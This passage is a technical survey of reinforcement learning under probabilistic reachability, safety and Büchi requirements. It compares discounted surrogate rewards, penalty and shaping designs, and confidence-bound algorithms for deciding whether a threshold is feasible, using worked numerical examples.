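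In the running example, the discounted sum in stage k is k(k − 1)/(k + 9) for LONG and 0.9(k − 1) for SHORT. The two are equal at k = 81. In stage 82, LONG leads by 0.089, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.012, so every stage from there on that doesn't fail returns LONG. If the gate opens one time in a million, the switch to LONG comes only after about nine million stages. In both cases, the learner outputs one policy after another, and from some stage on they are all optimal, but it never detects that it has reached that stage.

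Palasamudram and colleagues criticise this method because its convergence depends on discount factors unconnected to the MDP's structure, so the analysis doesn't show when optimal policies emerge. They also note that it came without an implementation. Their own algorithm uses no rewards and estimates the transition probabilities. Their criticism of the published analysis is fair, but for plain reachability the missing connection is easy to supply. Suppose an optimal policy takes E steps on average, counted as before, and every suboptimal deterministic memoryless policy has a probability of reaching the goal at least Δ lower. Then the optimal policy has the higher discounted value as soon as k exceeds E/Δ. In the example, E/Δ is 10/0.1 = 100, close to the true threshold of 81. Neither E nor Δ is available to the learner, so this bound explains the convergence but doesn't provide a stopping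 rule.

### Deadlines make the reward exact

None of these problems arise when the requirement has a deadline. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) studies vehicles and other systems that move continuously under random disturbances and must reach a target set before an unsafe one within a fixed time. A run succeeds if at some moment it is in the target set and has not been in the unsafe set at any earlier moment. Written directly as a formula, this success condition is a maximum over products, but standard reinforcement learning needs a sum of rewards.

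The probability of reaching a target set by a deadline while avoiding an unsafe set can be written as an expected sum of rewards. The remaining time is added to the state, as Wang and colleagues do, and both sets are made absorbing, so a run that enters either one stays there. A run earns a single reward of 1 if it is in the target when time runs out. The expected sum of rewards then equals the reach-avoid probability for every policy. No discount is needed because a run collects at most one reward, and the Bellman equation has only one solution because the remaining time falls at every step, so no state can repeat. For the probability of staying safe until the deadline, only the unsafe set is absorbing, and runs that are still in the safe set at the end earn the reward.

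In the running example with eight steps, a learner with this reward can find the counting policy and its value of 0.952.

A discount factor below 1 can do harm here, depending on when the reward comes. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) analyse this in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, for games in which several agents learn at once, each with its own requirement on the probability of some event before a time limit H. If every run lasts exactly H steps and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies all values by the same factor and changes no decision. With H = 8 and γ = 0.9, the counting policy's value becomes 0.41 instead of 0.952, and dividing by 0.9⁸ recovers the probability. If runs end early on arrival, as in many implementations, discounting again favours early arrivals. At γ = 0.9 the learner would then choose SHORT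 however many steps are left. Adalat and colleagues show that the bias stays below a chosen ξ if γ is at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H), which is about 0.9987 for ξ = 0.01 and eight steps. Unlike the bounds for unlimited time, this one contains no unknown quantity.

A learner can replace unlimited time with a deadline, because a policy that reaches the goal in time also reaches it without a time limit. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* to apply a method they built for safety to reachability. As with discounting, failure is inconclusive, because a longer deadline might have succeeded. With the gate that opens one time in a million, no policy can meet the threshold of 0.95 if the deadline is shorter than about 693,000 steps.

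### Penalties for unsafe states

Learning to maximize a reach-avoid probability requires no penalty for unsafe states. If those states are absorbing and give no reward, a run that enters one never receives the reward for reaching the goal. Penalties are used when the requirement is only to stay safe. Chakraborty and colleagues give a reward of −1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, 1 plus the expected return equals the safety probability, and with discounting it approaches that probability as the discount factor γ tends to 1.

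Below that limit, the error is in the opposite direction from the one for reachability. Discounting shrinks late penalties, so a score of 1 plus the discounted value is an upper bound on the safety probability. The score can therefore be used to disprove feasibility but not to prove it. For example, a machine that breaks with probability 0.01 at every step will eventually break with probability 1, so its safety probability is 0, but its score is 0.917 at γ = 0.9 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99. Chakraborty and colleagues run their planner with γ = 0.95 and accept its suggestions only after a separate program has verified the resulting controller on a known model, so a misleading score can make them miss a solution but not accept an incorrect one.

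Many designers combine both requirements in one reward, with 1 for reaching the goal and −c for entering an unsafe state. Without discounting, the learner then maximises the probability of reaching the goal minus c times the probability of becoming unsafe. This is not equivalent to setting a threshold for each probability. The robot in the previous section had to reach the goal with probability at least 0.7 and become unsafe with probability at most 0.06. Its action A has expected reward 0.9 − 0.1c, and its action B has expected reward 0.5. Below c = 4 the learner always picks A, which is too dangerous, and above c = 4 it always picks B, which reaches the goal too rarely. At c = 4 all mixtures of the two have the same expected reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer the feasible ones.

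A large enough penalty can enforce complete safety, provided that complete safety is possible. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how large. They want to switch between an experimental controller and a trusted backup so that an aircraft never enters an unsafe state and otherwise collects as much reward as possible, for instance by using the experimental controller often. If the system is deterministic with n states and rewards between 0 and r_max, they set the reward in unsafe states to

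−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

A memoryless policy that ever becomes unsafe in such a system does so in fewer than n steps, so even after discounting, the penalty is larger than r_max/(1 − γ), and the other rewards cannot add up to more than that. Every unsafe policy therefore has a negative value and every safe one a value of at least 0, so a safe policy exists exactly when the best value is at least 0.

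In an MDP, an unsafe policy may enter an unsafe state only rarely, so the penalty has to grow to compensate. Miller and colleagues divide the penalty by the least probability of any path of length n, which is at least bⁿ if b is the smallest nonzero transition probability. For ten states, γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the penalty is about 111 in the deterministic case, but with b = 0.1 it can rise to about a trillion. Many neural networks use single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so rounding would erase ordinary rewards added to a penalty that large. A learner without the value of b also cannot compute the penalty.

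In simulations of cars and aircraft with deterministic dynamics, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum episode length, up to 400 steps. The learned switch stayed safe in all the scenarios they report, while two common lookahead methods sometimes failed. This guarantee differs from a threshold because, where every useful policy carries some small risk, a penalty of this size rules out all of them, including those that an operator with a threshold of 0.999 would accept.

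### Potential-based shaping

A reward that comes only at the goal is sparse. In a corridor of 30 cells, a learner whose entries all start at 0 sees no difference between its actions until it first reaches the goal by chance. Ordinary Q-learning then passes the information back by one cell at a time. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, the potential, and adds

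γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a whole run, with discounting, Φ(s′) enters with a plus sign in one step and with a minus sign in the next, and the two cancel. Only −Φ(start) is left. All policies lose the same amount.

Suppose the designer of the corridor knows the distance d from each cell to the goal and sets Φ = γ^d, except at the goal, where the run ends and Φ = 0. If γ = 0.99 and the learner is 20 cells from the goal, a step closer gives a reward of 0 and a step away gives −0.016, so the learner can tell the two apart on its first visit.

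The same cancellation means that shaping cannot repair a discounted objective. In the running example with γ = 0.9 and Φ(start) = 0.5, SHORT drops from 0.81 to 0.31 and LONG from 0.47 to −0.03. The gap between them is what it was, and the learner still settles on SHORT, possibly sooner. To compare a shaped value with a threshold, one first has to add Φ(start) back. (Miller and colleagues also call their method reward shaping, but their penalty changes the ranking of policies, and is meant to.)

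Without discounting, even the ranking of policies can change. After the other potentials cancel, the current state's potential remains, whereas discounting would have shrunk it toward zero. If both rooms in the earlier example have potential 0.8, and the goal and the trap have potential 0, a policy that moves between the rooms forever collects 0 at every step. A policy that takes the exit always loses 0.8 and gains 1 half of the time, for an average of −0.3. Even a learner that computes every value correctly will therefore choose the loop.

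## Rewards for staying safe forever and for goals that need memory

The rewards described so far depend on a single event, either reaching a goal or entering an unsafe state, which isn't enough for many requirements. A controller that must stay safe forever never finishes, so there is no step at which to reward it for success. Penalizing unsafe states is enough when safety is the only requirement, but a robot that must also keep making deliveries can avoid every penalty by standing still. If a robot must reach A, then B, and never C, its current position doesn't show whether it has succeeded, because it can be at B without having been to A.

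### Tracking progress with an automaton

A variant of the running example changes only the goal, which is no longer absorbing and has a single action, RETURN, that leads back to the start. The robot has to fetch a parcel from the goal and bring it to the start without falling into the trap. This is "reach A, then B, and never C", where A is the goal, B is the start and C is the trap. A reward for being at the start would also go to a robot that never leaves it.

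The standard solution is to add an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads the states of the run. Here its states are empty, carrying, delivered and failed. It moves from empty to carrying at the goal, from carrying to delivered at the start, and to failed at the trap. The product MDP pairs each MDP state s with an automaton state q. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), where q′ is the state the automaton enters from q after reading s′.

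| Pair | Action | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| (start, empty) | SHORT | (goal, carrying) 0.9, (trap, failed) 0.1 |
| (start, empty) | LONG | (goal, carrying) 0.1, (start, empty) 0.9 |
| (goal, carrying) | RETURN | (start, delivered) 1 |

The start now appears twice, and a reward of 1 on first arrival at (start, delivered) expresses the requirement. This is again a reachability problem, so discounting still biases the learner towards SHORT. The learner can run the automaton alongside the process without knowing P, because the automaton reads only states that the learner already observes. A memoryless policy for the product is a finite-memory policy for the original MDP. If the start had one door to A and another to B, the policy could choose between them based on the automaton's state.

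Pairing each state of the environment with a state of the automaton makes the table larger. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a robot must repeatedly check on a baby, return to its charger and alert an adult if the baby wakes, while avoiding a danger zone. The automaton for this task has 47 states, so a grid of 20 cells becomes a product of 940 pairs.

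### Visiting marked states infinitely often

If the robot must instead make deliveries forever, the automaton returns to "empty" after each one. The robot's position again shows all the progress that matters, so the three original states are enough. With the goal marked, the requirement is to visit a marked state infinitely often, which is the Büchi condition.

The Büchi condition can also express the other requirements. For "stay safe forever", the marked pairs are those in which the automaton has not yet read an unsafe state. Once it reads one, it moves to an unmarked "failed" state and stays there. A run therefore visits marked pairs infinitely often if and only if it stays safe forever. For a task that ends, the final pair is absorbing and marked.

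Researchers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about infinite runs, and use software to translate the formulas into automata. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a growing trend towards stating learning objectives in LTL or as ω-regular languages, the broader class that automata with a Büchi condition can express. Some requirements, such as "eventually settle in A for good", need an automaton that guesses when the run has settled, because no finite part of the run can show this. Bozkurt and colleagues treat each guess as an extra action that changes the automaton's state without moving the robot. A wrong guess spoils the episode, but the learner can guess differently in the next one.

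The maximal probability of meeting a Büchi condition equals the maximal probability of reaching an end component that contains a marked state. It can't be higher because, with probability 1, the states a run visits infinitely often form an end component, and the run fails if none of them is marked. It can't be lower because, once the process is in an end component with a marked state, a policy that picks at random among the component's actions visits all its states infinitely often with probability 1.

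In the delivery example, the start with LONG and the goal with RETURN form such a component. The robot starts in this component, so the maximal probability is 1, and "always LONG" achieves this. Under "always SHORT", the robot survives n trips with probability 0.9ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows.

When the model is known, verification tools find these components by searching the graph of possible transitions, then solve a reachability problem. For learners without that graph, the following three designs instead reward visits to marked states.

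### A constant reward at marked states

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, has the simplest design. The learner receives a fixed positive reward at marked states and 0 elsewhere, with an ordinary discount factor γ. If the run must keep visiting each of several kinds of marked states, a visit to one kind earns nothing more until the run has visited the others. The paper states that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of meeting the requirement.

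In the delivery example this is true once γ is high enough. A robot that always takes SHORT visits the goal nine times on average before it falls into the trap, while one that always takes LONG keeps visiting the goal forever. With a reward of 1 per visit, SHORT is worth 6.5 and LONG 4.5 at γ = 0.98, but SHORT is worth 7.6 and LONG 9.0 at γ = 0.99.

The design fails when a policy takes a risk only once and then collects rewards faster. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) point out that a Büchi condition does not depend on how often a run earns rewards. A policy that is certain to visit a marked state every ten steps is better than one that, with probability 0.5, visits a marked state at every step and otherwise never visits one. In their counterexample, giving all marked transitions equal rewards leads to a policy that can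 fail, although another policy succeeds with probability 1. They were criticizing an older design by Sadigh and colleagues, which in the simplest case also gives a constant reward.

Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, defend the constant reward against a counterexample from the same group. Going left leads to a loop that meets a marked state every third step. Going right leads with some probability w to a state that pays at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Left is worth γ²/(1 − γ³) and right is worth w/(1 − γ), so the learner prefers left only if

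γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) > w.

The left-hand side grows with γ but never reaches 1/3, so if w is 0.5, right is worth more than left for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.99 the values are 33 for left and 50 for right, and at γ = 0.9999 they are about 3,333 and 5,000. With a threshold of 0.95, the learner would return an infeasible policy however close γ was to 1.

Hasanbeig and colleagues concede that for some probabilities no γ below 1 works, but reply that their algorithm learns in episodes and so allows γ = 1. The sum of rewards is then infinite for both loops, so they compare the first n rewards from each and favour the left loop, which is certain to receive them. But the left loop needs 3n steps to collect n rewards and the right loop needs only n, and their algorithm ends each episode after a fixed number of steps. In 300 steps, the left loop collects 100 rewards and the right loop collects 150 on average,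 and the defence fails whenever w is above 1/3. Their general proof assumes that the discounted value is a constant multiple of the probability of success, but in the counterexample the multiple is 33 for the left loop and 100 for the right.

### A small chance of jumping to a rewarded sink

Hahn and colleagues change the process so that the speed of a loop no longer matters. They add an absorbing target state. Each time the process takes a marked transition, it jumps to the target with a small probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The learner then maximises the probability of reaching the target.

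A run avoids the target through n marked transitions with probability ζⁿ. This tends to 0 as n grows, so a run that takes marked transitions forever reaches the target with probability 1, however long its loop is. In the counterexample, left now scores 1 and right scores w, for every ζ.

The score can still be too high, because a run can jump to the target from a marked transition that it would have taken only a few times before failing. In the delivery example, "always SHORT" has a true probability of 0, but its score is 0.9(1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.9ζ), which is 0.47 at ζ = 0.9, 0.083 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.009 at ζ = 0.999. "Always LONG" scores 1 at all three values. Hahn and colleagues prove that a policy's score is never below its true probability and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of marked transitions before the run settles in its final end component. For SHORT, f is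 9. If the exact maximal score is at most p, no policy is feasible, but a score above p does not prove that one is.

If some policy succeeds with probability 1, it ranks first in theory for every ζ between 0 and 1, but learning is less exact. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with 41 states and a single choice between two branches. The bad branch has marked transitions all the way to its final region but none inside it, while the good branch has them only in its final region. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each. At low values of ζ, the estimates for the two branches were equal because a run on the bad branch almost always jumped to the target before reaching the final region. The estimate for the bad branch fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

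A high ζ delays the reward, though. At 0.99, a run takes a hundred marked transitions on average before it receives any reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) therefore give a reward of 1 at every marked transition and use the jump only to end the run. This divides every policy's old score by 1 − ζ to give its expected total, so the ranking stays the same but the rewards start at the first marked transition. The jump can also be removed by giving a reward of ζⁱ at the i-th marked transition after the first, which they summarize as "discount whenever you have earned a reward".

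### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues discount every step, by a factor that depends on whether the state is marked. A marked state gives reward 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Any other state gives reward 0 and multiplies all later rewards by γ. With γ = 1 and γ_B = ζ, this is the 2020 design of Hahn and colleagues scaled by 1 − ζ. With γ_B = γ, it is the constant reward scaled by 1 − γ.

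Consider a loop that meets one marked state every m steps, and let V be its value at the marked state. The process receives 1 − γ_B there, passes m − 1 unmarked states and is then back at the marked state, so

V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · γ^(m−1) · V,

which gives

V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γ^(m−1)).

The true probability of visiting the marked state infinitely often is 1. With γ_B = 0.9 and m = 10, V is 0.56 when γ = 0.99 and 0.99 when γ = 0.9999.

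Raising both factors towards 1 together does not help. If they are equal, V tends to 1/m, the frequency of marked states, which is how the constant reward went wrong. When both factors are close to 1, V is roughly

1 / (1 + (m − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)),

so V tends to 1 only if 1 − γ shrinks faster than 1 − γ_B. Bozkurt and colleagues state the condition as

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1,

with γ_B also tending to 1. For example, 1 − γ_B could be the square root of 1 − γ. Under this condition they prove that every policy's value converges to its probability of meeting the Büchi condition.

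The factor γ_B has to approach 1 for the same reason as ζ, to limit what a run can earn before it fails. The values at the start in the delivery example show both errors:

| γ_B | γ | SHORT (true probability 0) | LONG (true probability 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

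Raising γ_B lowers the value of SHORT, but it also lowers the value of LONG until γ is raised enough to compensate. One error raises values and the other lowers them, so a value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability. Comparing a value with a threshold p does not show whether the probability is above or below p unless the sizes of both errors are known.

Bozkurt and colleagues used the factors in the last row in their experiments. In one, a robot on a grid had to reach a safe cell and stay there without ever entering an unsafe one, though it slipped sideways in a fifth of its moves. The shortest route had a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, Q-learning had found a detour that succeeds with probability 1.

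### Setting one discount factor to 1

Several later papers set γ = 1, which makes the value of every loop with a marked state exactly 1. However, the Bellman equation can then have more than one solution again, because it doesn't determine the value at the trap. The remedy resembles the one for plain reachability. In their 2024 paper on uniqueness, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, setting the value to 0 in every final region without marked states leaves only the correct solution.

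A unique solution doesn't guarantee that repeated updates approach it, because without discounting a single update may not reduce the largest error at all. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that for a fixed policy they do if all values start at 0. Discounting at the marked states reaches the other states after enough updates. Let ε be a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and let n be the number of unmarked states outside the hopeless final regions. Every n + 1 updates then multiply the largest error by at most

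1 − (1 − γ_B)εⁿ.

For "always LONG" with γ_B = 0.9, ε is 0.1 and n is 1, so the error shrinks by at least 1% every two updates. The bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 918 updates, but about 500 are enough. With ten unmarked states instead of one, the bound would guarantee a reduction of only one part in a hundred billion every eleven updates.

This result applies to evaluating one policy with known transition probabilities. Xuan and Wang leave value iteration and Q-learning at γ = 1 open. Both can change the policy between updates, and a state that the old policy only passed through can belong to a hopeless region under the new one. Its value may already be above 0 by then, and later updates need not bring it back down. This problem does not arise with γ below 1, because every update multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

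### How close to 1 the parameters must be

These convergence results all establish that good parameters exist, but the conditions on those parameters involve quantities the learner doesn't know. For the jump design, Hahn and colleagues show that (1 − ζ)f must be smaller than δ, where f is now the largest value over all memoryless policies and states, and δ is the gap in probability between the best policy and the next best. For the two discount factors, Bozkurt and colleagues require every value to be within half the smallest gap between two policies' probabilities.

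Shao tries to make the choice practical. His reward is a generalisation of the two-discount design in which the payment at a marked state can depend on how many marked states the run has already visited. Small early payments make it less tempting to collect a few rewards on the way to a dead end. If U is the largest payment, a constant payment of U is the same as γ_B = 1 − U. His theorem says that suitable values of U and γ exist, and the proof sketch proposes

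U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + F).

Here C is the expected number of marked states a run visits before it ends in a hopeless region. F is the expected number of unmarked states a run visits before it settles in a good region, and N is the expected number of steps between marked states in that region. In the main example, C and F are at most 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

These formulas can be used to set parameters, but they don't bound the error in the learned value and contain no term for the gap between policies. Suppose one route succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise enters a trap immediately. Another succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise passes ten marked states before the trap. Once a run succeeds on either route, it visits a marked state at every step. With U = 0.1, the second route scores 0.965 and the first 0.95, apart from a common factor, so the learner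 picks the worse route. The condition of Hahn and colleagues, applied at the start state, would require U to be below 0.05.

Shao also states that C and F are at most the number of states divided by the minimum transition probability p_min, and that N is at most the number of states. The delivery example contradicts the bound on N, because it has three states and LONG returns to the goal every 11 steps on average. The bound on F fails for a process that needs twenty heads in a row from a fair coin and starts again after each tails. This process has 21 states, so the bound is 42, but getting twenty heads in a row takes about two million steps on average.

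With γ_B = 0.9 in the delivery example, 1 − γ = 0.0005 is small enough for the value of "always LONG" to exceed 0.95 when the gate opens one time in ten. If the gate opens one time in a million, 1 − γ must be below about five billionths. The jump design needs no such adjustment for a slow gate, but it does for a trap that rarely catches the robot. If SHORT fails one time in a million instead of one in ten, 1 − ζ must be below about 50 billionths for its score to fall below 0.05. A learner that has seen neither the gate open nor the trap catch the robot cannot tell which values of γ or ζ it needs. A different reward would not remove this difficulty, because no translation of reachability into discounted rewards is robust for all transition probabilities.

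## Searching with confidence bounds until the threshold question is settled

A surrogate reward has a parameter that the learner can't set reliably. Wang and colleagues do without rewards. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success for each state and action, and samples until the bounds show which side of the threshold p the best probability is on. It then reports whether a feasible policy exists.

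### One step left

With one step left, each action has a fixed probability of leading straight to the goal, and the question is whether any of these probabilities exceeds p. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out with an unknown probability, and the player learns about an arm only by pulling it.

Suppose the learner has tried an action N times and a fraction q of the tries succeeded. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers strays from its expected value, the true probability lies in the interval

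q ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm cuts the interval off at 0 and 1, and gives an untried action the whole range from 0 to 1. It then repeats three steps:

1. Try the action with the highest upper bound, breaking ties arbitrarily.
2. Recompute that action's interval.
3. Stop with "yes" if some lower bound is above p, or with "no" if every upper bound is below p.

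An action with a high upper bound either is good or has been tried only a few times. Trying it again either helps establish a "yes" or lowers the upper bound that prevents a "no".

In the running example, SHORT succeeds within one step with probability 0.9 and LONG with probability 0.1. Take δ = 0.05 and suppose, for simplicity, that the observed fractions always equal the true probabilities. Each interval has half-width √(1.844/N). For p = 0.8, SHORT's lower bound passes the threshold once the half-width is below 0.1, which takes 185 samples. LONG adds at most three more, because after three samples its upper bound is 0.88, and SHORT's never falls below 0.9. For p = 0.95, neither action meets the threshold, and showing this requires SHORT's upper bound to fall below 0.95. That takes 738 samples of SHORT and three of LONG. A learner that tried both actions equally often would need 1,476 samples.

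Wang and colleagues' first theorem guarantees a correct answer with probability at least 1 − |A|δ, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.9. Halving δ raises it to 0.95 and increases the number of samples from 185 to 220. All their theorems assume that the best probability is not exactly p.

### A deadline of several steps

For a longer deadline, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. Let V_h(s) be the best probability of reaching the goal from s within h steps, and Q_h(s, a) the same probability if the first action is a. V_h is 1 at the goal and 0 at unsafe states. Write T(s, a, s′) for the fraction of tries of a in s that led to s′, and N(s, a) for the number of tries. The bounds for h + 1 steps follow from those for h steps:

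lower Q_{h+1}(s, a) = max{0, Σ T(s, a, s′) · lower V_h(s′) − r}

upper Q_{h+1}(s, a) = min{1, Σ T(s, a, s′) · upper V_h(s′) + r}

Here r is √(ln(2/δ) / (2N(s, a))), and δ may differ from step to step. The lower and upper bounds on V_h(s) are the highest lower bound and the highest upper bound among the actions in s.

The paper prints the second formula with a maximum instead of the minimum, and with the lower values of V_h instead of the upper ones. If the formula were used as printed, the upper bound could never fall below 1 and the algorithm could never stop with "no". The algorithm did stop with "no" in the experiments, so the errors are presumably only in the text.

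One interval for each state, action and number of steps is enough, because it only has to cover the error in averaging the true values V_h(s′), which are fixed but unknown. Replacing these values with their upper bounds can only raise the result. The same samples can therefore be used for every h. The guarantee only covers the existence of a feasible policy. The obvious candidate is the policy that picks the action with the highest lower bound at every step, but it needs a separate check because the intervals were not built around its own values.

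With two steps and p = 0.95, the best plan in the running example is LONG and then SHORT, which succeeds with probability 0.91. LONG's upper bound is 0.91 plus its own half-width plus 0.9 times SHORT's half-width. The algorithm samples SHORT for the last step and LONG for the one before, so both half-widths shrink at about the same rate, and it answers "no" after about 4,160 samples of each action. With a single step it needed 741 samples in all. Most of the increase comes from the uncertainty about SHORT, which is now included in LONG's upper bound. The best probability is also closer to the threshold, but that alone would raise the requirement only to 1,153 samples.

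According to the second theorem, the algorithm stops with probability 1, and its answer is correct with probability at least

1 − N · |A| · (δ₁ + … + δ_H),

where N is now the number of states that are neither goal nor failure, and H is the deadline. Stopping with probability 1 gives no number of samples in advance, since the wait depends on how far the best probability lies from p. The many intervals cost less than one might expect. With 25 states, five actions and ten steps there are up to 1,250 of them, and an overall error of 5% requires δ = 0.00004 for each. But δ enters only through a logarithm, so each interval needs about three times as many samples as at δ = 0.05.

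In each iteration, the implementation samples a next state for every combination of undecided state and number of steps left. This requires a simulator that can start from any state, which reset() and step(a) don't provide. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary episodes would also work, as long as the agent keeps trying the promising actions in every undecided state often enough.

### Unlimited time

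Without a deadline, the answer is still "yes" if the lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal within h steps is above p for some h. An upper bound below p doesn't prove the answer is "no", because runs may reach the goal after step h.

Wang and colleagues therefore check the formula and its negation side by side. No policy reaches the goal with probability above p exactly when every policy fails with probability at least 1 − p. In PCTL the second search concerns

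P^min_{>1−p}(¬a₁ R ¬a₂),

where ¬ means "not" and R is the "release" operator. A run satisfies ¬a₁ R ¬a₂ exactly when it doesn't satisfy a₁ U a₂. After finitely many steps, a run has certainly failed only if it is in a state from which the goal is out of reach, such as the trap. The probability of having entered such a state can only grow with h. Once its minimum over all policies has a lower bound above 1 − p, the answer is no.

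Each search begins with a horizon of one step. It adds a step whenever, in every state, the action with the highest upper bound also has the highest lower bound, since more samples would then hardly change the plan for the current horizon. The errors δ_h shrink geometrically, for example by half with each step, so their sum stays finite. The third theorem shows that the procedure again stops with probability 1. The error bound is the one from the second theorem, with the longer of the two horizons and the larger of the two counts of undecided states.

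The second search has to recognise states such as the trap, but finite runs alone can't show that a state is a trap. Suppose a process has stayed in the same state for a thousand steps. It may be unable to leave, or it may have a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step. In the second case, it would stay for a thousand steps with probability 0.999, but would eventually leave with probability 1. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of ever succeeding is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite series of tails can distinguish the two cases.

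The same problem arises with any requirement to stay safe forever. A tank that hasn't overflowed in a year may still have a tiny chance of overflowing each day. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows the graph of possible transitions, though not their probabilities. It can then find the end components in which a policy can stay safe forever. (A known lower bound on the transition probabilities can replace the graph.)

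Their search for a "yes" makes little use of this knowledge. In the running example with p = 0.95, the errors from repeated use of LONG add up to ten times the half-width of its confidence interval, so the lower bound can't pass the threshold before about 73,800 samples of LONG, even with δ fixed at 0.05. No samples are needed if we use the graph, which shows that LONG leads only to the goal or back to the start, so "always LONG" reaches the goal with probability 1.

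The third theorem also fails in some processes that satisfy its assumptions. In the two-room example, no policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.5, so at p = 0.6 the search for a "yes" never ends. The search for a "no" never ends either. A policy that keeps moving between the rooms never enters the trap, so the minimal probability of entering it is 0 for every horizon. Wang and colleagues define the decided states of a release formula as the union of suitable end components. This definition is right for the maximal probability of staying safe but not for a minimum over all policies, where it would count the two rooms as certain failures and make the algorithm wrongly stop with "no" at p = 0.4. Shrinking each end component to a single state beforehand, as Kueffner and colleagues do, avoids both errors.

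### Stopping when the data look good

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of samples fixed in advance, but the algorithm checks its confidence intervals after every iteration and stops as soon as they favour an answer. Wang and colleagues' proof applies the usual error bound to the runs that stop at iteration k. Those runs are not typical, because some of them stopped just when an estimate was far from the true value.

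This gap affects the theorems as well as the proof. Suppose there is one action and both the threshold and the true probability are 0.5, a case the assumptions exclude. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical result on how far averages deviate from their expected value, the observed fraction will at some point differ from 0.5 by more than the half-width of the interval. The algorithm then stops, and by symmetry half of its answers are "yes". If the true probability is instead slightly below 0.5, the assumptions hold and "yes" is wrong. But when the difference is small enough, nearly half of the answers are still "yes", while the theorem allows at most 5% of answers to be wrong at δ = 0.05.

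Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for Hoeffding's interval and other standard ones, the probability that the interval contains the true value at every sample size can be 0. They find that most published methods that learn an MDP by repeated sampling and solving take intervals valid for a fixed sample size and reuse them as samples accumulate, and they consider the correctness proofs of those methods invalid.

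They also looked for cases where programs with Hoeffding's bound fail reliably, but found none because the bound is wide. For a fair coin and δ = 0.05, a single interval based on many tosses misses the true value about 0.7% of the time, rather than the 5% that δ allows. The damage is therefore largest when the best probability is very close to the threshold.

Time-uniform bounds fix this problem because they are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. If the number of samples can't exceed M, replacing δ by δ/M is enough, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows by adding up the error probabilities of the M possible stopping points. Without a limit, the learner can allow an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the n-th sample, since these values add up to δ. *Multi-thresholding Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses intervals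 of this form to find arms that meet several thresholds. In the one-step example, these intervals raise the 185 samples of SHORT to 889 and the 738 to about 4,170.

Better time-uniform intervals, called confidence sequences, avoid this drawback. One kind is built by testing every candidate probability x against a running forecast. After n samples with k successes, the forecast probability that the next sample succeeds might be (k + 1)/(n + 2). For each new outcome, the learner divides the outcome's probability under the forecast by its probability under x, and keeps a running product of these ratios. If x is the true probability, the product has expected value 1 at every sample size, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The learner can therefore discard x whenever the product exceeds 1/δ.

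This test needs about 160 samples to separate SHORT's 0.9 from 0.8, and about 300 to separate it from 0.95. The original intervals needed more samples in both cases and lacked the guarantee. In experiments on standard verification models, Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than the earlier sound method. Wang and colleagues' algorithm could use such intervals without any other change.

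### How far the method is model-free

Wang and colleagues call their method model-free, in contrast to methods that first estimate all transition probabilities and then analyse the resulting model. Their algorithm has no separate estimation phase, and it spends few samples on actions that soon look poor. But it counts how often each action led from each state to each next state, and its recursion uses the transition probabilities estimated from these counts.

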